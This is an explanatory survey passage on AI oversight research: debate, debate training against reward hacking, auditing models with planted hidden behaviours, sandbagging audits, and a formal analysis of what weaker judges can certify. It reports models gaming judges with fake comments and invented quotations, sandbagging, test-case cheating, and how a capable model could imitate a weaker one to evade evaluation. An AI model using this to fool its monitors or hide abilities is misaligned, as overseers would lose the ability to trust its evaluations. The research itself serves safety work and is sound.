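These estimates already assume that the overseer can use intermediate models. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and intermediate models help only when the game favors the overseer. Suppose that the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage against an opponent of equal ability, and that each point of general ability adds one point in the game. An overseer facing an opponent 400 points stronger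 then wins 50% of the time. If it first oversees a model 200 points stronger, which oversees the opponent, each step has a 76% chance of success and both succeed 58% of the time. Without the initial advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

In debate, better judges won more often, while better debaters did not make the judge's task harder. Recchia and colleagues warn that this may be weak evidence about judging, because the questions stayed equally difficult and the better judges may have known more of the answers. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents did win more often, because more of their hidden functions worked. The working functions were no harder for the overseer to detect.

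Giving the judge less to decide may help when questions are too hard for it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, started with pairs of models that disagreed on expert-level questions, where at least one had the right answer. In a standard debate, neither model could change its answer, and the judge was right 49.2% of the time, about as often as if it had picked between the two at random. In the alternative, the models could change their answers and looked for the exact point on which they disagreed. The judge was then right 62.1% of the time, and the weakest judges gained the most.

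Much of that improvement came from the models agreeing on an answer, which the judge usually accepted. Jiang and colleagues, who assume that the models are honest, show that when the models usually agree, accuracy depends mainly on them and hardly on the judge. If both models make the same mistake, or cooperate to deceive, the judge will probably accept their answer.

### Training with debate

The debaters in these experiments had not been trained to persuade their judges. Wen and colleagues found that training a model to win approval can teach it to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a critic can slow reward hacking. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge replaces the people in RLHF.

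Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions and stayed unchanged during training. The trained model's success rate began slightly below the judge's own 67% and soon exceeded it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the solutions got worse, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with the truth. The model learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's own, and about 90% of its solutions contained these by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

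In debate training, the same model also learned to act as a critic. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes that went to its solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the right answers. A gain of two points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. That stability matters more for tasks without known answers, where a developer can't tell when the model has started to get worse and training should stop.

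The critic was rewarded for winning, so late in training it rarely confirmed correct solutions, even though it was instructed to. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored long answers. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake. In a similar experiment on easier problems, Wells and colleagues found that the critic learned to exploit the judge with false objections.

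Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to make up quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them as real. Letting the solver reply to the critic helped, and the trained model was nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a single critique. With the normal judge, the solver's reply brought no benefit. Elasky and colleagues had also found no benefit from such replies, but they tested finished models rather than training them.

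## Auditors looking for behaviours planted in language models

Unlike a debate judge, who has to decide whether an answer is right, an auditor has to find out how a model tends to behave, often without knowing which tendency to look for. To test an auditor, researchers can train a tendency into a model and keep it secret from the auditor. They then know the right answer and can score the auditor against it.

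Marks and colleagues used this method in a 2025 auditing game, in which four teams of people examined a model with a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%. People also can't play the same game again once they know the answer.

A language model can repeat an audit as often as researchers like, because each run starts with no memory of the last. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an automated auditor that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

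### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test by planting 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. One copy always flatters the user, another subtly favors Russia's interests in discussions of foreign policy, and another gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally. The team made four models for each behavior, combining two ways of planting it with two levels of resistance to disclosing it, for a total of 56. The models rarely disclose their behavior when asked directly.

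The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The researchers told it that they had planted a behavior in the model it was auditing, but not which one. It questioned that model, using any extra tools it had, until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and then submitted up to ten guesses. Another model, which was given the right answer, counted the audit as a success if any guess captured the behavior. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, so the overall success rate for each set comes from 896 audits. The table shows some of the results.

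| What the auditor had besides ordinary conversation | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Batches of unfinished documents for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of replies that the model must finish from a given opening | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| A way to shift the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

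For the three best tools, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time. When the auditor had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation. The researchers had tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may make them look slightly better than they are.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. They trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrated it and the other half on invented documents that described it. Auditors using the best tool, which makes a model continue documents, succeeded in about 85% of audits of the document-trained models. Their overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of about 31% for the conversation-trained models. Among conversation-trained models with the stronger resistance to confessing, 9 of the 12 tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than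 2.1 percentage points.

The best tool may partly recover the content of the training documents instead of revealing how the model behaves. Its 85% success rate is therefore weak evidence that it would find a behavior that developed without such documents.

### Clues that the auditor did not use

Tools often produced evidence that never led to a correct guess, sometimes because the auditor ignored the tool. In two-thirds of the audits that offered the basic version of the document tool, the auditor never tried it.

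Other tools distracted auditors. Some auditors read summaries from Petri, an automated system that holds long test conversations with a model. They questioned the model about a third as often as auditors without the summaries, and half of them used their questions to investigate possible problems raised in the summaries. Auditors with the summaries found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 without them, but found a model's strong concern for animals in 37 of 64, down from 60. Shifting a model's internal activity toward honesty often made it confess to faults it did not have, and auditors wasted time investigating them.

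The auditor also misread good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A tool that labels patterns in a model's internal activity pointed to programming competitions and the format of their inputs and outputs, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor mistook the enthusiasm for a habit of pleasing the user.

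Sheshadri and colleagues explain that it is easy to check a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one. Some tools helped the auditor by suggesting what to ask. In ordinary conversation, the auditor rarely discovered that the model gave Anthropic's researchers special treatment. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behavior in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

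### What ten guesses leave out

All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behavior, and the auditor was told this in its instructions. The benchmark measures how well an auditor can name a planted behavior, but not whether it can tell a model with a hidden behavior from a model without one, because an auditor isn't penalized for suspecting every model.

The success rate is therefore a hit rate without a false-alarm rate. Suppose an auditor correctly reports flattery in 58% of its audits of flattering models. Its d′ is about 1.8 if it reports flattery in 5% of its audits of other models, but zero if it reports flattery in 58% of them.

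Allowing ten guesses makes success easier. An auditor that never talked to the model and always submitted the same ten common worries about AI would succeed in 21% of audits if three of the 14 planted behaviors were on its list. The model that scores the guesses rejects vague ones, which limits this kind of luck but doesn't eliminate it. Comparisons between tools are more trustworthy, because the auditor could submit ten guesses whichever tool it had. An increase from 35.5% to 58.0% is hard to explain unless the best tool provides real information about the models.

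A developer would also have to investigate the wrong guesses. An auditor that submits ten different guesses in each audit and succeeds in 58% of audits identifies the planted behavior with fewer than 6% of its guesses. Some of the others may describe real faults that Llama already had.

### Auditing models with nothing to find

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) measured false alarms by including an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B. Their auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read up to 50 recorded answers to questions such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?" instead of questioning the models itself. It then described the hidden behavior or concluded that there was none. The model had answered under one of three sets of instructions. The table shows the auditor's verdicts on the unmodified model after it had read 50 answers.

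| What the model's instructions said | "No hidden behavior" | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Only its name and developer | 53% | 47% |
| It has a secret goal and should be open about it | 49% | 51% |
| It has a specific goal, must state it and must never deny it | 8% | 92% |

With so many false alarms, an alarm is weak evidence of a hidden behaviour even if the auditor never misses one. Under the mildest instructions, an alarm would be at most 2.1 times (1/0.47) as likely for a model with a hidden behaviour as for one without. If one model in ten had such a behaviour, at most 19% of alarms would be correct. Under the strictest instructions, an alarm would be at most 1.1 times as likely, which gives a developer almost no evidence of a hidden behaviour.

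The experiment's design probably contributed to the false alarms. The strictest instructions led the unmodified model to invent a goal, usually keeping users engaged. The researchers also told the auditor to commit to the most likely behavior even if the evidence was weak, in effect asking it to use a low criterion.

An alarm about a specific behavior can be much more informative. Prasanna and colleagues also tested another control model with nothing planted, under the strictest instructions. For 12 of the 14 AuditBench behaviors, at most 1.5% of its answers contained a matching confession, even at the training stage with the most confessions. The exceptions were promoting itself and seeking an emotional bond with the user, at 16.5% each. An ordinary chatbot may well make such statements when pressed to name a goal, so an auditor's report of either behavior is more likely to be a false alarm.

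In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compared five models that each had a hidden fault, such as laziness, with five matching models without one. They tried ten ways of getting each model to reveal a fault, 100 times each. The models without the faults gave incriminating answers about as often as the faulty ones. An auditor who tested only the faulty models could have mistaken those answers for successful detections.

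Human auditors raise false alarms too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models and asked which were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during tests. Two were, and three were benign. In the first phase, the team could question the models and examine their internal activity. In the second, it could also train them on a few correct answers to see whether their scores jumped.

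In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones.

| Audit | Models with the behavior flagged | Benign models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
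| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

After 160 hours in the first phase, the team looking for sandbagging considered only one model fit for release, and it was a sandbagger. In the second phase, the team flagged that model and cleared one of the benign ones, but no longer flagged the other sandbagger. It judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin tosses would get two or three right on average. The opposing team had made the game deliberately difficult by giving some benign models odd but harmless habits to provoke false alarms.

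Tossing a coin for each model would classify all five correctly only about 3% of the time, but five models are too few to estimate an auditor's error rates. The saboteurs were probably easier to catch because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. The two studies also used different auditors and planted behaviors, though, which may explain some of the difference.

### When the planted behavior is missing

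Planting a behavior supplies a reference answer only if the model acquires it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of their Llama models in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behavior, and every model showed the behavior more often than the unmodified Llama did. That is a fairly low bar, since a model could pass by showing the behavior only slightly more often.

Kane and colleagues set a higher standard when they screened 13 AuditBench models, using versions based on a smaller model, Qwen3 14B. They chose two conditions in advance. A model had to show its stated behavior in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to do so more often than the unmodified Qwen, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only seven models passed. The six that failed included the models meant to flatter users,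 to defer to them, to promote themselves and to favor Russia.

A model can fail this screening because it rarely shows the planted behaviour or because the unmodified model shows it almost as often. If the behaviour is practically absent, an auditor who finds nothing is right about the model but gets no credit. If the unmodified model behaves much the same way, an auditor can name the behaviour correctly without detecting anything the planting changed.

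A success rate is hard to interpret if some models lack the behaviour they were meant to have. If only 7 of 13 models had theirs, an auditor that found all seven and made no lucky guesses would score 54%. A score of 35.5% would then mean finding about two-thirds of the behaviours that were present. These numbers are only illustrative, because the screening did not cover the Llama models behind AuditBench's main results.

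Training can also introduce behaviors that nobody intended. Sheshadri and colleagues searched more than 11,000 audit transcripts and found that in about a fifth of them, the model had continued past its own answer and written the user's reply as well. They traced this to a mistake in the training data, corrected it and repeated their experiments. An auditor that reported the problem would have been right about the model but received no credit, because the problem had not been planted.

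### From planted behaviors to stronger models

Claude Haiku 4.5, the auditor in AuditBench, is newer and probably more capable than its target, Llama 3.3 70B, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a weaker auditor can judge a stronger model. It does show that an audit can fail when the auditor isn't weaker than its target, because Haiku missed the planted behavior in 42% of audits even with the best tool. Haiku could presumably understand everything Llama wrote, but it still had to find the right situation to test.

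A more capable judge is not always better at detecting a hidden intention, as Amram found in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026). Amram secretly instructed Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, to wish the user harm but to act helpfully, and removed any answers that looked suspicious. The judge was Olmo's base model, the version that existed before its developers trained it to be an assistant. For each answer, it calculated how probable the text would be from a secretly harmful assistant and from an ordinary one. The evidence from all the answers was

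Σ [log P(answer | secretly harmful) − log P(answer | ordinary)].

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, like the one for a reported bullet match, summed over many answers. With 30 answers, the area under the curve was 0.94, where guessing would give 0.5. GPT-4.1, a much more capable model, scored 0.48 when Amram showed it the two possible sets of instructions and asked which had produced each answer. The Olmo assistant itself scored 0.36.

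Many weak clues can together support a reliable judgement. In a related test, the base model had to distinguish number sequences written by an assistant told to love owls from those written by one told to love trains. With a single sequence, the area under the ROC curve was 0.62, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.43. If the sequences are independent, using 30 of them should multiply d′ by √30, to about 2.4, and raise the area to 0.95. Amram measured 0.96.

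Someone has already written down the two possibilities that this method compares, an advantage auditors often lack. The intentions also came from instructions rather than training. No one has tested whether a small judge could detect a hidden intention in a much more capable model.

An auditor might instead examine a weaker copy of the suspect model. Prasanna and colleagues trained new models to imitate the answers of 14 AuditBench models to everyday questions. Under the strictest instructions, the original models confessed in 22% of their answers on average. Copies built from Llama 3.3 70B confessed in 65% at their peak, compared with 18% for copies built from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers suspect that imitation passes on hidden tendencies best when the copy and the original start from the same model. If so, the method may not work with a copy weak enough to be trusted.

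Behaviours that arise in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training can leave a compact trace inside a model, which would make planted behaviours unusually easy to detect. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that decides for itself to hide its abilities might reveal the plan in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt when auditors try to expose it.

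Kane and colleagues tested a detection method on behaviors that nobody had planted. They trained a model briefly on examples of a suspected behavior while letting only a small share of its adjustable parameters change. They expected a model that already had the tendency to learn more under this restriction. Their measure was

behavior after restricted training / behavior after unrestricted training.

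Other researchers had searched for prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, behave strangely. They found some that led it to claim falsely that it had run code, but none that led it to lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters free to change, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviors.

Unlike the AuditBench auditor, this method needs examples of the behavior it is meant to find, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often it misses behaviors or raises false alarms. It is also less certain whether a model really has a behavior when nobody planted it. A search can prove that Qwen sometimes makes false claims about code, but failing to find a prompt that makes it angry doesn't prove that no such prompt exists.

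## A proof about what a less discerning evaluator can certify

An auditor who finds nothing cannot always tell whether there was anything to find. In *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), Mahran works out mathematically what a judge can prove about a system when they cannot tell some things apart. The results apply to both people and AI systems.

The idea goes back to Mahran's *Perception Lie Paradox* (2012), which asks whether two people can find out if they perceive the world the same way. Someone who sees tomatoes in the color you see as blue would still call them "red", because they learned that word for that color. Mahran imagined a judge who could look directly at both people's perceptions. If the perceptions look different to the judge, they are different, but if they look the same, they may be the same or the judge may be unable to see the difference.

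### Inputs that look the same

In Mahran's model, a person or system perceives an input and chooses a reply based only on what it perceived. Inputs that the person or system perceives identically belong to the same group. Mahran calls the set of all groups a partition and uses "discrimination" for this sorting, whether or not the person or system acts on it.

Write P(s) for what a judge perceives when it receives input s. The first result, a lemma, is that

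if P(s) = P(t), then the judge's verdict on s equals its verdict on t.

Mahran sums up the result as "judgement is bounded by perception". The proof's only step is that the same calculation on the same input gives the same result. A judge who looks only at the final answer of a mathematical solution must therefore give the same mark to a valid solution and a flawed one with the same answer.

Suppose there are four possible inputs, numbered 1 to 4. A judge cannot tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, but can tell either of the first two from either of the last two. The table compares this judge with three systems.

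| | Groups | What happens with this judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | {1, 2} {3, 4} | |
| Sharp system | {1} {2} {3} {4} | Can pass every test the judge can grade |
| Blunt system | {1, 2, 3, 4} | Fails once the judge has tried one input from each of its two groups |
| Mixed system | {1} {2, 3} {4} | Fails once the judge has tried both 2 and 3 |

One party is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates. The sharp system is sharper than the judge, and the blunt system is less sharp. The mixed system is neither, because it separates inputs 1 and 2, which the judge cannot do, but does not separate 2 and 3, which the judge can tell apart. Mahran expects this to be the usual case for systems built in different ways.

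### The two theorems

A judge can grade a test only if it can tell apart the inputs that need different answers. This judge can grade the question "Is the number greater than 2?" but not "Is the number even?", because 1 and 2 look the same to it. An answer key would let it grade the second question, but the judge and the key together could then tell 1 from 2 and would count as a sharper judge.

Mahran's main example is the echo test, in which the judge sends an input and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from that input. The sharp system can pass by replying 1 whenever it receives 1 or 2, and 3 whenever it receives 3 or 4, because the judge cannot distinguish 1 from 2 or 3 from 4.

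The first theorem generalizes this strategy. A system at least as sharp as the judge can work out which of the judge's groups an input belongs to. In any test the judge can grade, all the inputs in a group have the same acceptable replies, so the system needs only one acceptable reply for each group. The theorem assumes that every input has at least one acceptable reply.

The blunt system cannot do this. It can't tell the four inputs apart, so it must give them all the same reply. If it replies 1 or 2, it fails when the judge sends 3 or 4, and if it replies 3 or 4, it fails when the judge sends 1 or 2. Trying one input from each group is therefore enough to make it fail, but a judge who tries only 1 and 2 may see no failure.

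The same holds in the second theorem for any two inputs that a system merges. If no reply is acceptable for both, the system will get at least one of them wrong. The theorems differ because a system can ignore a distinction it perceives but cannot act on one it does not.

The mixed system has three groups and the judge has only two, yet the judge can still detect a weakness in it. So a judge can expose a specific weakness in a system that makes more distinctions overall than the judge does, provided the judge can tell the relevant inputs apart.

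### Why a pass sets only a minimum

There are 15 ways to sort four inputs into groups. A system that passes the echo test on all four inputs must separate 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, which leaves four possibilities. The system may have the same groups as the judge, also separate 1 from 2, also separate 3 from 4, or separate all four inputs. Mahran proves that no other test this judge can grade would narrow these possibilities further.

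Passing therefore shows only that a system's discrimination meets some minimum. If two systems both pass, the judge cannot tell which discriminates more finely. It may still be able to tell which is better at a task, because systems that perceive the same things can differ in how often they answer correctly.

A failure is informative only if the system cooperates. The sharp system could deliberately give the same reply to 2 and 3 and fail just as the mixed system does. Even a system that tries to pass may fail if it doesn't know which replies the judge will accept. Mahran counts a system as cooperative only if it knows this and passes whenever it can. A failure by such a system proves that it merges two inputs the judge can tell apart.

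*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. A failure alone therefore does not show that the capability is missing, because the system may not have tried. Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that evaluations can show what AI systems can do but cannot set an upper limit. The usual explanation is that evaluators may not have found the right prompt or given the system the right tools. Mahran adds that the limit also depends on what the judge can perceive. A developer who argues from behavioral tests alone that a model lacks a dangerous ability must assume that the model was cooperating.

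If a capable system answers exactly as a weaker one would, no judge, however discerning, can tell the two apart from their answers alone. The theorem shows that such an imitation is possible, but not that any model attempts it or could work out what the weaker system would say.

A failure is also not a good sign that a system is hiding an ability. If the judge tries every input, any system that really can't tell apart inputs the judge can tell apart will fail on at least one. A system that hides its extra ability by answering as the judge's equal will pass on all of them. An auditor who treated failures as evidence of concealment would accuse every honest weak system and clear the one hiding its ability. Mahran therefore recommends also testing any method for detecting concealment on honest weak systems.

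### Harder questions need a judge who can check the answers

Asking the system a harder question does not change what the judge can tell apart. It would be harder for a system to say whether the number is even than whether it is greater than 2, but this judge couldn't tell whether the answer about evenness was right. Prompting the system more skillfully doesn't help either.

Harder questions do help when the judge can check the answers, for example with a test that runs a program. The check lets the judge distinguish answers that it could not tell apart on its own. A new question may also expose a system that imitates a weaker one imperfectly.

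Mahran predicts that if a judge cannot detect a hidden ability, working harder to draw it out will not help, while a sharper judge may succeed. Nobody has tested this prediction directly, and some evidence seems to go against it. Researchers have trained models to hide an ability unless given a password, then recovered the ability with better prompts or a little further training. Mahran replies that the prompts worked because the imitation was imperfect, and that further training produces a different model. The prediction covers only abilities that stay hidden despite the extra effort, which makes it much weaker than it first appears.

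A judge gets no warning when it reaches its limit, because a pass looks the same whether or not the judge was discerning enough for the task. The newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes growing evidence of a related problem, in which benchmark scores stop rising because of the judge's errors rather than because the models have stopped improving.

### Judges with different blind spots

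One remedy is a more discerning evaluator, and sometimes the same evaluator can become more discerning by looking differently. *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?* reports that people with normal color vision can distinguish 88.5% of otherwise matching pairs of surfaces outdoors, and 81.5% indoors, just by tilting them.

A second judge can also help without being sharper than the first. Suppose the second judge's groups are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. This judge can tell 1 from 2, which the first cannot, but cannot tell 1 from 3, which the first can. Together they separate all four inputs. Mahran calls the combined sorting the "join" of their partitions, and it separates every pair that at least one judge separates.

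Color vision is a familiar example. The Ishihara test for color blindness uses plates with numbers or patterns made of colored dots. *Contrast Sensitivity and Colour Vision Tests for Early Detection and Monitoring* explains that some plates are visible only to people with normal color vision, while others are designed for people with red–green deficiencies. A person with normal color vision and a person with a red–green deficiency could therefore each read plates that the other could not.

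Adding a judge helps a panel discriminate better only if the new judge separates a pair that no existing member could. A copy of the first judge would add nothing. A third judge with the groups {1, 4} and {2, 3} would help either of the other two alone, but would add nothing to a panel that already has both. Model judges that make similar mistakes may therefore add little to one another, to the extent that those mistakes come from missing the same distinctions.

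Judges with different blind spots benefit from that difference only if they also share what they notice. If one member of a panel of three sees a flaw and the other two don't, a majority vote discards the finding. This may be one reason Jain and colleagues' panel caught more invalid comments when a minority of its judges could reject a comment.

Mahran uses a set of worked solutions to show the value and the limit of a second judge. Each solution has one of ten final answers and either valid or flawed reasoning, which makes 20 kinds. A judge who reads only the answers can sort them into ten groups. A second judge who reads only the reasoning can sort them into two, and together the judges can distinguish all 20 kinds. Suppose a model can recognize flawed reasoning but hides this by always replying with a valid solution that has the same final answer as the input. It passes the first judge's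 echo test on all 20 inputs but fails the joint test on the ten flawed solutions. A model that couldn't follow the reasoning would fail in the same way. Adding the second judge therefore makes it possible to confirm the ability in a model that shows it, but the two judges still cannot tell a model that hides the ability from one that lacks it.

A judge can also combine several sources of information about one system, such as its answers, its written reasoning and a log of its actions. If the system can affect only one of these sources and the judge checks that they are all consistent, the system can hide only differences that every other source misses. A log that the system cannot edit is therefore more useful than another explanation that the system writes.

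Researchers can also look for differences in a model's internal activity. If a measurement of that activity differs between two inputs, the model represents them differently. If the measurement is the same, the model may still distinguish the inputs, unless the measurement captures everything in the part of the model it reads. Internal measurements therefore usually provide another minimum, not a maximum, for how many distinctions the model makes.

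### Who evaluates the evaluator

Since a verdict depends on what the judge perceives, someone should check that the judge perceives enough. The judge cannot do this alone, because inputs 1 and 2 look the same to it and nothing it perceives when it sees them separately could reveal that they differ. Another judge would have to tell them apart, and then someone would have to check that judge too. Mahran argues that even a short regress of this kind has no secure end point, because nobody has certified the last judge.

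A judge can learn of its own blind spot from a more discerning adviser. Suppose the judge cannot tell input 1 from input 2, and the adviser consistently replies "yes" to 1 and "no" to 2. The judge sees what looks like the same input receive two different replies, and can infer that the adviser perceives something it does not. But it cannot tell whether the adviser's answers are correct or reversed.

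The regress can sometimes stop without a sharper judge. The researchers who tested firearms examiners didn't have to be better at comparing scratches, because they had fired the guns themselves and so knew the right answers. Forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Testing a judge with planted errors also works, but it certifies the judge only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. The regress is most troubling for questions that have neither a known answer nor a clear outcome, such as whether a research plan is wise.

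### Replies that depend on chance or memory

The theorems assume that the same input always produces the same reply. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a system that merges two inputs could pass by luck. Suppose it merges 1 and 3, and its reply looks like 1 to the judge with probability λ. Its reply looks like 3 with probability at most 1 − λ, so its chance of passing on both inputs is at most

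λ(1 − λ) ≤ ¼.

If the judge tries each input m times and the replies are independent, the chance of passing every time is at most (¼)ᵐ. With five tries per input, that is less than one in 1,000. Randomness therefore weakens the second theorem only slightly when the judge can repeat its tests.

Memory is a bigger problem because a system that remembers earlier questions can give different replies to the same input, and Mahran's proofs don't cover this case. An evaluator can avoid this problem by restarting the system before each test, but the results may not apply to an AI agent that keeps notes while it works for weeks.

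### Tests that leave most inputs untried

The guaranteed minimum also requires the judge to try every input, which is impossible when testing a language model. A system might merge just one pair among 1,000 inputs and otherwise answer as the judge expects. If its reply to that pair suits one of the two inputs, it fails only on the other. A judge who tries 100 of the inputs at random then has a 10% chance of finding the failure.

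How much this matters depends on the claim the judge wants to make. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) distinguishes estimating a system's average failure rate from certifying that it never fails. However the system works, 10,000 random tests give the average to within about one percentage point, but certifying that it never fails is much harder.

To see why, imagine a system that receives strings of 40 zeros and ones, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. It answers correctly except on one block of 1,001 consecutive strings, and the block could be anywhere. The chance that a million tests include any string in the block is at most

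1,000,000 × 1,001 / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0009.

The evaluator will almost certainly see a million correct answers, just as it would from a perfect system. It can't improve its chances of finding a failure by choosing each test in light of earlier results, because correct answers don't reveal where the block is. It also can't rule out such a failure just because the system is simple, since a very small program can produce it. The average it measures would be almost exactly right, because the system fails on fewer than one string in a billion.

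Knowing something about how the system can fail makes certification easier. Wu and colleagues give the example of a system known to compute a parity function, which indicates whether an odd number of chosen digits in a binary string are 1. Any wrong choice of digits gives the wrong result on exactly half of all strings, so twenty random tests would miss the mistake about once in a million times. Nobody knows of a comparable guarantee for the mistakes of a large language model.

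*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models that may behave differently in situations that testers rarely sample. If such a situation comes up in one random test in 10,000, 10,000 tests have about a 37% chance of missing it. The paper proves that behavioral testing cannot settle whether a model is safe when few tests are expected to reach such situations. It also proves that measurements inside the model can overcome this limit under suitable conditions.

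### Telling inputs apart is not the same as understanding them

A photocopier would pass the echo test perfectly, because it can reproduce every page and so separate each from the others, but it understands none of them. Language models can usually copy their prompts too. When they can, they are never less sharp than their judge by Mahran's definition, and the second theorem hardly applies to them. Such a model fails to recognize a flawed proof because it can't use the differences it detects.

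This greatly limits the practical value of the guaranteed minimum. A system that merges two inputs with different correct answers must get one of them wrong, but separating them does not guarantee that it gets either right. Similarly, the first theorem shows that a sharp system's perception does not prevent it from passing, but it does not show that the system can work out the answers.

The conclusion about maximums depends less on this distinction. A system can fail to use an ability it has, whether that ability is noticing a difference or solving an equation. Behavioral tests therefore cannot prove that a system lacks either kind of ability unless evaluators have some other reason to think it was trying.

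### When perception is graded

Neat groups describe noisy perception poorly. Halpern (2018), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, gives the example of sugar in coffee. Nobody can taste a single extra grain, so a cup with no sugar tastes the same as a cup with one grain, which tastes the same as a cup with two, and so on. If cups that taste the same always belonged to the same group, a cup with 1,000 grains would be in the same group as one with none, but the difference is easy to taste.

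Halpern explains the puzzle with a robot that measures sweetness in steps of ten grains, with an error of less than four grains. The same cup can produce two neighboring readings, so the robot calls two cups equally sweet if their readings are no more than one step apart. It then always matches cups that differ by one grain and never matches cups that differ by 30. The readings still form separate groups, and Halpern concludes that we can keep these groups if we sort individual tastings instead of cups.

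*Fechnerian Scaling* (2021) raises another objection to a chain of matching items. People compare two weights by holding them in different hands or lifting them at different times. The same weight therefore counts as two different stimuli when held in the left hand and in the right, and a chain of comparisons has to keep track of which is which.

Mahran's lemma still holds in Halpern's version, because the robot must give the same verdict whenever it has the same readings. But a judge usually wants to know about the cups, and the same cup can produce different readings on different occasions. Mahran leaves open how far the theorems extend to graded perception, a question the formulas for d′ partly answer.

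The limit on maximum claims still holds. A taster with a d′ of 2 can imitate one with a d′ of 1 by adding random noise to each impression before answering. If the noise has a standard deviation of √3, the total standard deviation rises from 1 to √(1 + 3), or 2, which halves d′. The weaker taster cannot imitate the stronger one. Mahran cites a general result of this kind that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953.

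The second theorem becomes probabilistic. Suppose a taster is given a plain cup and a sweetened cup separately and must identify each. A taster who cannot tell them apart gets both right at most 25% of the time. With the best criterion, a taster with a d′ of 0.5 gets both right 36% of the time, and one with a d′ of 2, 71%. Even the taster with a d′ of 2 has a 97% chance of making at least one mistake in ten rounds. A single failure therefore no longer proves that a system merges two inputs. The judge has to estimate d′ from many trials, and can certify a minimum only with a stated level of confidence.

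A judge may be able to detect a small difference that seemed invisible by averaging many impressions. A judge with a d′ of 0.1 can reach a d′ of 1 by averaging 100 independent impressions, because d′ grows with the square root of their number. But if two proofs look equally convincing every time, d′ is zero and repetition does not help.

The rule about adding judges changes too. An extra judge can be useful without noticing anything new, because averaging reduces the noise. Two judges who notice the same things, each with a d′ of 1, reach about 1.4 together if their noise is independent. Running the same model judge twice helps less, since its second verdict is likely to repeat many of the errors in its first.

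## Outside testers and reviewers of frontier models

Evaluators of a new frontier model have no known answer to check their findings against, as they do when researchers have planted a behavior in a model. To learn how the new model tends to behave, outside organizations have to watch it work or examine the developer's evidence. In the autumn of 2026, the security company Gray Swan counted how often models cheat, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) replayed an incident in which a model had attacked a real target, and the evaluation group METR reviewed a developer's claim that its models were safe enough.

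### Counting how often agents cheat

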